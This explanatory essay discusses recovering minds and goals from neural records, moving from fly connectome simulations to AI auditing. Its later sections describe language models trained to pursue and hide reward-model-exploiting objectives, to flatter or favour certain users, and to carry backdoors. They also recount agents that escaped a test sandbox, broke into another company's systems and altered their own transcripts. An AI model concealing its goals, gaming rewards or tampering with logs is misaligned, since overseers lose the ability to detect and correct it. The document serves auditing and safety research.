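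Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hayworth, who advised Eon privately, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in degrees. Eon acknowledges that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does, and lists hunger, learning and hormones among the things largely missing.

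In September 2026, a team from the Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge and Google filled one of the gaps by publishing a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons and the nerve cord still joined to the brain. Within two days, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a graduate student working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra had used the map to fly a virtual insect around the video game Minecraft. Many similar demonstrations followed. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined those with available source code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it had been trained too heavily on a single song and failed on others.

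### One wiring diagram, many patterns of activity

A simulated brain can perform a task well even when some of its neurons respond differently from those in the real brain. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, and training gave them different cell settings. The networks fell into three groups by how a cell type called T4c responded. In real flies, T4c responds to upward motion. It responded to upward motion in the first group and downward motion in the second, and had no preferred direction in the third. The average error on the task was 5.297 in the first group and 5.316 in the second, a difference of less than half a percent.

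Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem more generally in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to represent a brain whose connectome is known. A second network, the "student", had the same connection strengths but started with different cell settings, such as how strongly each cell responds to its input. They trained the student by adjusting only those settings, then checked whether its cells behaved like the teacher's.

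A student could learn to produce the teacher's output while its internal activity remained quite different, and the connectome often did little to narrow the possibilities. But training the student to also match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons made the activity of the unrecorded neurons match too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory in the same way, saying that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity and that a few recordings can identify the real one.

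A toy circuit shows why a few recordings can be enough. Suppose cells A and B both receive a signal s and pass it to an output cell, which adds what it receives. A multiplies the signal by a and B multiplies it by b, so

output = a·s + b·s = (a + b)·s.

If the animal's behaviour requires an output of 2s, any settings with a + b = 2 will produce it, such as (1, 1) or (0.5, 1.5). Knowing the wiring and the behaviour is therefore not enough to tell which settings the animal has. But if a recording of A shows that a = 0.5, then b must be 1.5, and there is no need to record B. Similarly, in the fly networks, keeping only those in which T4c had the correct direction was enough to select the correct responses in two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9.

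Nobody can make such recordings from a brain after fixation. They would have to come from the same person before fixation or from other people, or researchers would have to infer the cell settings from molecules in the tissue. The neuroscientists surveyed about emulation also rated it as more likely to work when the map came with recordings from the same individual.

A map that includes connection strengths reduces the problem. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they knew only which cells were connected, the median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections but 0.38 in those with 80%. When they also had rough estimates of connection strength, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This is another reason for a record to include the size of each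 synapse.

### When different settings give the same behaviour

A record does not necessarily have to contain every setting of every cell. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled the circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of their three-cell model, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties, and found that widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

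Larger models show the same thing. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes simulations of the dentate gyrus, the region where the MIT team labelled fear memories. The researchers found 47 model networks that could respond distinctly to similar inputs, which is one of the region's functions. Four of these networks had similar activity and performed about equally well, but their synaptic strengths varied greatly and some lacked certain connections.

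If only the rhythm matters, someone rebuilding the crab's circuit could use any settings that produce it, so a record doesn't have to distinguish between them. Similarly, a record of a mind can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the mind's values.

It is hard to know which differences are harmless. In the toy circuit, connection strengths of (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) give the same output as long as A and B receive the same signal. If only A receives a signal s, the first circuit outputs s and the second outputs 0.5s. Two reconstructions of a person might likewise behave the same way in everyday life but differently when offered a large bribe. To show that a detail is unnecessary for recovering values, researchers would have to test the situations in which values matter, including rare ones.

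### General rules and individual detail

Much of the information a simulation needs can come from animals other than the one being simulated. Shiu's team took the electrical properties of neurons from experiments on other flies. This was Hayworth's main point in a 2015 reply to Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies *C. elegans* and had written that a map of connections is not enough to simulate a nervous system. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth agreed that nobody could yet simulate the worm, but attributed this to ignorance of how its types of neuron and synapse work, which he thought decades of "side" experiments on other worms could remedy.

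Write k for this general knowledge of the species and r for the record of one individual. A person's values are then recoverable if

H(V | r, k) = 0,

meaning that no uncertainty remains for someone who has both. Researchers can collect k at any time, even centuries after the person's death, as long as other members of the species are available to study. They can never replace anything missing from r that varies between individuals.

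The worm is an unusually favourable case because researchers can study the same neuron in thousands of animals. Nobody can match a human neuron with its counterpart in another person, so general rules about human brains will have to describe types of cell. The individual's record must then contain whatever distinguishes one cell from others of its type. Even a rule about types may not hold for every member of a species. According to 新智元, researchers who compared the male fly's map with others found 262 cell types that only males have.

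The successes of the fly models are mostly evidence about what flies share. Shiu's experiments tested different flies from the one whose brain had been sliced and imaged to make the map. That fly's wiring predicted the behaviour of the others because nearly all hungry flies extend their proboscises to sugar. The experiments did not test whether the map also shows what the mapped fly had learned, such as an odour to avoid. A person's values depend much more on this kind of individual detail than a fly's response to sugar does.

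Hayworth asked Hendricks if scientists who knew everything about how worm neurons work in general could tell from one worm's detailed wiring whether it had learned to avoid a smell. Hendricks replied that they might not. In one kind of taste learning, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to a set of synapses. He knew of no evidence that the shape or pattern of the connections changes, though nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

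A comment below the exchange suggested that Hendricks used "connectome" to mean a diagram of which cells connect, while Hayworth used it to mean everything an expert could infer from detailed images of the tissue. Even on Hayworth's definition, the receptor would be a problem if its move left no trace in the images.

### A prize for reading one animal's memory

Hayworth's group offers a $100,000 prize for decoding a memory, which is a public version of this challenge. The Brain Preservation Foundation said it launched the Aspirational Neuroscience Prize to get neuroscientists to debate what their field might achieve by the 22nd century, including whether it could map whole preserved human brains (Hayworth 2019, *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*).

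A simulation like Shiu's would not win, because an innate response to sugar is not a memory. The winner would have to take general rules about what a change in a synapse means, learned from other animals, and apply them to one animal whose history they did not know.

In July 2025, Hayworth, Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston held an online session to discuss candidate papers for that year's award. They planned to present it in November, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025). The prize was still on offer at the November event, held alongside the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, where a panel debated whether anyone could decode a memory from a map of synaptic connections alone. The panel included Michał Januszewski of Google Research and Sven Dorkenwald of the Allen Institute,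 who both map brains, according to The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections*.

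## A language model trained to hide its objective

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic set a challenge similar to the memory-decoding prize, but for recovering a goal instead of a memory. They trained a language model, a neural network that generates text, to pursue an unwanted objective and conceal it. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then tried to identify the objective.

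Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, call this kind of investigation an audit. An auditor asks what goals a system has and how it came to have them. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective.

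### A goal built around a grader

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot with the help of a second network, called a reward model, which learns to imitate human judgements of responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about those mistakes might learn to seek high scores for their own sake, even when this leaves its users worse off.

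To create a model with a hidden objective, Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and score responses lower if they advise the user to see a doctor. The researchers generated blog posts, company memos and scientific abstracts that treated the biases as real, often citing a fictional Oxford study. They then trained one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on these documents. After this training, the model could describe the biases but did not yet exploit them.

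Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The model learned to exploit the biases but sometimes admitted it when asked, so the researchers added another supposed bias, a heavy penalty for any response acknowledging that flaws in the reward model might affect a chatbot's behaviour. They also trained the model to withstand questions designed to extract a confession.

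### A goal or a collection of habits

Training on 47 habits might have taught the model only those habits. If the model aims to please reward models, it should also do things it was not trained to do, once it learns that reward models score them highly.

The researchers tested this with the five biases they had held back. The model had read about these biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them, yet it exploited them more and more as it trained on the other 47. It did so much less when the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, so the effect depended on what it had read.

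The researchers also tested biases that the model had not seen in training. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor blocks of computer code, and asked about a different article. The trained model tended to put needless code blocks in its answer. A model that imitated anything it read would do the same, so they also tried articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before training on the 47 biases, it made almost no difference whose preferences the article described. Afterwards, the model was more likely to follow those of reward models.

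The model had an objective by Marks and colleagues' definition, because it acted consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones outside its training.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

The three teams with full access received the weights and three sets of training data. The largest contained 4.5 million pieces of text, of which only one in 10,000 discussed the biases. The other two held about 70,000 example conversations and 10,000 high-scoring responses from reinforcement learning, respectively. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, received none of this.

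To pass, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. The habit was one of the five biases held back, so it did not appear in the example conversations. The trainers accepted an answer if it attributed the habit to the supposed biases of reward models and identified more than 90% of those biases.

Two of the teams used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activations into many "features". Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, and researchers interpret it by looking at the training texts that activate it most.

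One researcher on Team 1 found the model's hidden objective in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that activated most strongly on the documents about reward models.

Team 2 needed 11 hours, or 31 person-hours. It first listed strange responses, such as film recommendations added to unrelated answers, and looked for features that were active during these responses. This led the team to a few example conversations in which the trainers had accidentally left a label marking hidden reasoning. The team used the label to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, a technique called "prefilling", which revealed more odd behaviours. When the team put its list of odd behaviours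 into a single prompt, one of the most active features was about reward-model biases.

Team 3 agreed not to use sparse autoencoders and took six hours, or ten in total. The team started the model's replies with a line about what to remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but first searched for a fictional name it had noticed, Carlos Mendoza. That search found one of the documents because the model that wrote them reused the same few names. Marks and colleagues call this an artefact of the experiment, but they think the planned searches would have worked immediately.

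Team 4 spent more than 14 hours on the problem, or over 70 person-hours in total. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It did notice that the model, when asked, rated its own sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

### What the training data contributed

The most useful comparison is between Team 3 and Team 4. Team 3 had the weights, but in practice it only exchanged text with the model, as Team 4 did, so the main difference between their resources was the training data. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the game that access to the data "proved crucial". But with only one team on each side, skill or luck could also explain the result, and Anthropic's employees may have had a better idea of where to look.

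The data helped because the documents showed the teams what to ask. A team that had found one could ask the model what it knew about reward-model biases and get a list. The data could also rule out wrong explanations. Team 4 had to consider that the trainers might have taught the model each odd habit separately. Anyone with the example conversations could see that none of them contained a poem ending with a verse about the poem itself.

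Marks and colleagues are confident that Team 4 could still have succeeded, because Team 3 had extracted the words "Oxford study" through text alone, and the model described the biases in detail when asked directly about that study. The information was in the weights and Team 4 had enough access to extract it, but the team never asked the right question.

The experiment is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than Team 1's speed suggests. After the game, the researchers gave Team 1's sentence to an ordinary search tool that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the incriminating documents ranked 20th. The search tool had no access to the model, so Team 1 may have found the document because it resembled their sentence, without reading anything the model concealed.

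Better evidence comes from a harder case, in which an auditor who searches the data for an omelette recipe containing chocolate finds only more recipes. But Anthropic reports that while the model writes such a recipe, features about reward-model biases are active alongside those about cooking. Changing the strength of the bias features changed the chance that the model would produce the biased text, although for some biases the effect was the opposite of what was expected.

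Real training data may be much less helpful. These documents stated the model's objective almost outright, but a goal that emerged gradually during reinforcement learning might not appear in any text. The auditor would then need other parts of the training record, such as the rewarded responses and their scores.

### When a model stops giving itself away

Some of the methods that worked on this model depended on its failure to conceal its objective consistently. Marks and colleagues had trained it to hide the objective when it replied as an assistant, but it could also generate other kinds of text. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation as well, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. When they asked it to continue a passage describing the assistant from outside, it revealed crucial information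 11.4% of the time.

Later models may not have these weaknesses. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. After the model was trained not to confess, both of these methods failed almost completely, as did an automated interrogator that already knew the hidden objective.

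The activations still contained a trace of the objective. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary version of Llama, which had never processed the documents about biases. One of the autoencoder's features was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all of which reward models supposedly prefer. The feature also responded to the documents describing the biases. But it responded to chemistry terms too, and the researchers did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether an investigator would have recognised its importance.

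### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Team 4 might have done better with more time, but no amount of observation would have removed a deeper difficulty. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions can fit one policy, which is an agent's complete pattern of choices. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour represent the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

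Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every reward doubles, or rises by the same amount, the agent's preferences stay the same. Further observation can resolve other cases. A commuter who always takes the same train may love trains or may have no car, and lending them a car would help show which. But this reasoning assumes that the agent chooses what is best by its own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent with two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into choices, and includes whatever errors and biases the agent has. The policy π is the result:

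p(R) = π.

An observer sees an agent's policy π and wants to know its reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. So even someone who knew everything an agent would ever do could not rule out any goal without assuming something about the planner.

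Suppose a chatbot always puts chocolate in recipes and never advises anyone to see a doctor. Let R assign 1 to each of these choices and 0 to the alternatives. The opposite goal is then −R.

| Choice | Reward under R | Reward under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Add chocolate | 1 | −1 |
| Leave chocolate out | 0 | 0 |
| Omit the advice to see a doctor | 1 | −1 |
| Give the advice | 0 | 0 |

Three different agents would behave like this chatbot. A maximiser has the goal R and picks the option with the highest reward. A perfect bungler has the goal −R but always picks the option that scores lowest on −R, so it adds chocolate to everything although its goal is to have none. A rule-follower has no goal and applies two rules, "add chocolate" and "leave out the doctor".

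The difference would matter to anyone who restored one of these agents and tried to improve it. If they corrected the bungler's planning but left its goal unchanged, it would stop adding chocolate. The maximiser already plans well, so it would keep adding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the bungler, even though the bungler seems far-fetched. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The bungler needs hardly any more code than the maximiser, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs. The rule-follower is close to the simplest explanation possible, since any explanation must at least reproduce the policy. A realistic account of a person's particular desires and weaknesses is likely to be longer than either. These results are partly informal, because a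 program's length depends on the language it is written in, and an artificial language could make any explanation look short.

A complete record of behaviour therefore fails the test for preserving values. Two minds with opposite goals could leave the same record.

### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the field

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent wants or how it goes wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People make such assumptions constantly. When a chess player leaves a queen undefended, for example, spectators assume that the player blundered, not that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

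AI researchers often assume that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out an agent that usually chooses badly, but it misleads researchers when an agent keeps making the same mistake, because they then interpret the mistake as something the agent wants. A researcher who applied it to a compulsive gambler might conclude that the gambler enjoys losing money.

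New situations help distinguish a goal from a fixed set of rules. The article about code blocks tested this, since a model with only 47 fixed habits would have had none that applied to it. A single broader rule, such as "do whatever reward models are said to like", could still explain the model's behaviour. But that rule predicts the same behaviour as the goal, so an auditor could treat it as the goal for most practical purposes.

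The theorem applies only to an observer who sees nothing but choices. A training record shows that the developers repeatedly adjusted the model towards higher scores, which makes it very unlikely that the model is a perfect bungler, always choosing what it values least. The weights can also provide evidence, because many separate habits and one shared goal might produce the same text through different computations. A feature that is active across many of the biases, as in the Llama replication, is evidence of a common mechanism. The auditor still has to judge whether the model seeks or avoids what the feature represents.

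### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, to investigate 56 models.

Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, while others favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method showed the model examples of good concealment, and the stricter one also penalised examples of confession. Combining every behaviour with each teaching method and each concealment method produced 56 models.

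Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this concealment training, models taught with documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those taught with conversations to about 9%. After the stricter training, the rates fell to roughly 2% and 1%.

The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool, but it did not have the training data. It ended each audit with up to ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

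| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many plain-text openings, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | A helper model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
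| Petri | Supplies summaries of automated tests, many of them about sabotage | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adjusts the target's activations to push it towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only to generate text from the model. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught with documents and given the milder concealment training, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models given the stricter training.

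The combination of demonstrations and stricter concealment was the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is worrying because developers most need an audit when a model conceals its goals well.

The default agent rarely identified the models that favoured Anthropic's staff, because they behaved normally with everyone else. One tool made the models write the user's messages, and they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in their training conversations. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had taught the behaviour. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find it.

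### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without improving the audit. They suggest three reasons.

The agent often left good tools unused. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it tended to write openings that the model would probably have produced anyway, so the responses revealed little. Having a helper model generate many varied prompts solved much of this problem.

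Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without the tool, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued these leads.

The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

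So an audit can fail even when a tool has extracted the right information, just as someone could find the synapses that changed when an animal formed a memory and still not know what the animal had learned.

These models may also be easier to audit than real ones. The researchers planted a single behaviour in each through narrow fine-tuning, which other work has found to change a small and interpretable part of a model's activity. A goal acquired over months of varied training could be spread more widely. On the other hand, these models had hundreds of lessons in hiding their behaviour, which a model that acquired a goal by accident might not have had. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their concealment training may be unrealistic. Still, they expect real goals to arise from a mixture of influences that no document describes, which would remove the clue that all three successful teams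 relied on.

### How much auditors can read now

Newer methods have made the activations easier to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activations.

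In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed those with other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model's activations represented the conversation as a test but its written output didn't mention one. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require its descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked important findings with independent methods.

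Researchers are still far from fully understanding how a neural network works. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of explaining a network's mechanisms completely, and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For monitoring, the team uses tools that translate activations into text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

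Lindsey also says the need is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an investigator who has only the text may miss more of what happened. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are already understandable, even in models with trillions of weights, and that the field misread the early evidence against this. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, gives two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models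 work. The two sides may partly be judging different things, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them combine to produce a decision.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, partly by comparing each model with the version it started from. They also studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous information about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This agrees with the earlier finding that rounding the weights can bring supposedly forgotten text back, and is another case in which the weights contain something that ordinary behaviour doesn't show.

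### Keeping weights that nobody can read yet

An auditor can apply a new method to an old model only if somebody has kept the weights. This is a reason to store even a model whose goals no one can yet work out, because methods are improving quickly. In the 2025 game, every successful team relied on training data, but by May 2026 an automated agent could succeed without it on at least one misaligned model.

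An incident in July 2026 shows what investigators lose without them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

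Those records were not fully trustworthy. The agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not rule out better forgeries it had missed. METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry finds no sign in the reports that anyone examined the model's activations, during the incident or afterwards.

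The model is unavailable, but OpenAI may not have deleted it. A transcript cannot replace a model because, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain, different goals can produce the same actions. With the weights, investigators could change one detail of the situation at a time and see whether the agents still broke in. They could also feed in the original inputs and recompute, at least approximately, the activations behind each step. This would require an unaltered copy of everything the agents had read, including instructions, messages and command results, because the weights do not record what happened in a particular run.

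## Comparing a model with the version it was trained from

An investigator who has only a model's final weights can run the model and test it, but cannot tell which of its dispositions are new. A weight that ends at 0.50 may have started at 0.49 or at 0.10, and an earlier checkpoint shows which. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so subtracting the earlier weights from the final ones removes most of what the investigator isn't looking for. Nobody can do this with a person's brain, because no copy exists from before the person learned something.

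### The same text through two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of every sample. For each of the five positions they then calculated

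d = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

Suppose fine-tuning raises one activation from 2.0 to 2.3 on a text about football and from 5.0 to 5.3 on a text about tax. Subtracting the old value from the new one cancels the effect of the subject and leaves what fine-tuning added on every text, so d is 0.3.

The researchers used two methods to interpret d. They inserted it into the model partway through a simple prompt and noted which words the model predicted. They also added an enlarged d to the activations while the model answered everyday requests, which pushed its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cake methods when asked for something else.

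The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven existing models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats. An AI agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. With the results of the comparison and five questions, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. Without the comparison, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. In both cases the agent could question the model from before fine-tuning as well as the one after, so the advantage came from comparing their activations.

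On a smaller set of models, the agent did about as well when the researchers gave it an older checkpoint, from before the model was trained as a chatbot, instead of the immediate predecessor. An archive that lacks the immediate predecessor can therefore still be useful.

But these models were unusually easy to read. Each model's fine-tuning examples all shared a subject, so the model could improve its predictions by always leaning towards that subject. When Minder and colleagues added one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left little or no trace. A goal that a model acquired during months of varied training would probably be closer to these harder cases.

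But the two checkpoints can still hold the information even when the trace in the activations is weak. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a later project that Minder and Dumas also worked on, compares the models' outputs instead. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token a score for how likely it is to come next. The method subtracts the earlier model's scores from the later model's and counts which tokens' scores rise most often. If "cake" keeps rising in texts about football and tax, the fine-tuning was probably about cake.

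This method found more relevant tokens than the earlier one and helped an agent more at every mixture the researchers tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Mixing in ordinary text made the aim of the fine-tuning harder to detect but did not hide it completely. On models with many implanted biases, a task much like the auditing game, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

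### Reading the change in the weights

Both methods run text through the models, and the text an investigator chooses may not bring out a rare behaviour. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a method that needs no text. The aim was to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the prompt switches on. Here the phrase made a small model write code that contacted the wrong web address.

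A program subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, scored parts of the difference against every token in the model's vocabulary, and listed the most affected tokens on a single page. An AI model then read the page, together with six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. In one case, a row on the page showed that fine-tuning had pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test", the ending of every address in the tasks. None of the harmless fine-tuned models used for comparison showed this change.

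The AI reader flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor and 7 of 320 without it. When the description said the change of address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. So it was comparing what the fine-tuning had done with what the developer had asked for, and an audit consists largely of that comparison.

Bulut reports several limits to reading the weights. The same AI reader found 46 of the 47 backdoors when it instead saw how the two models' outputs differed on the six tasks. Reading the weights failed on all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights alone. Comparing outputs found 41 of those. The main experiments also used a model with only 270 million weights and didn't include an attacker who knew about the method.

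Some evidence suggests that weight differences can reveal broader training too. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights most. In widely used models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, these directions pointed to an emphasis on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, and the researchers found the relevant examples there.

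In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. With the adapter, the model could name a hidden topic without being given the phrase that triggered it. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. An investigator who doesn't know what sort of change to expect would not know which adapter to use.

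### When nobody knows which version is sound

An investigator may also have two versions of a model without knowing which one has the problem. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this situation as a game between two teams. The first team trains two similar models, one only on harmless data and the other on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour. The second team has to identify the compromised model, even though both perform almost identically on harmless data.

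With image classifiers, the second team was right every time when it had hints from the first team and used adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that make a network fail. Other techniques, including comparing the two networks' internals, gave less consistent results. Few of these methods worked on language models, where the second team again needed hints about the behaviour it was looking for.

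Backdoors can be much easier to detect when a model is compared with a clean version of itself. In an earlier experiment by Bulut, an AI model examined the weights of 17 pairs of models, each with one backdoored and one clean model, and identified the backdoored one every time. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Developers rarely have a clean version for comparison, so the nearest substitute is a checkpoint from before the suspect training. They should record which checkpoint came first and what happened in between, because a difference between two unlabelled files doesn't show which one has the unwanted goal.

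### A love of cats in a list of numbers

The cat-loving model that Minder's team examined acquired its preference through fine-tuning on lists of numbers, which contained no text about cats. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who made the model, described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly on a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 responses that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those numbers without ever showing it the instruction about cats.

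The researchers then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. Cats appeared in 39.0% of its answers, up from 9.5% before fine-tuning. With eagles, the rate rose from 4.7% to 71.9% under the best settings. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and models from the Llama family showed almost no effect with any of the animals tested.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained LoRA adapters of a suitable size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt the students had learned under, Qwen's standard opening instruction, which contains the name "Qwen". Without that instruction, the cat student mentioned cats in only 2.6% of its answers. Even sets of numbers generated in the same way differed in how well they passed on a preference.

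The paper's title may be too strong, though. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses adapters or another method.

Cloud and colleagues also found that the preference generally did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. They gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters, and a toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how it works. Let the network's number and its liking for cats be

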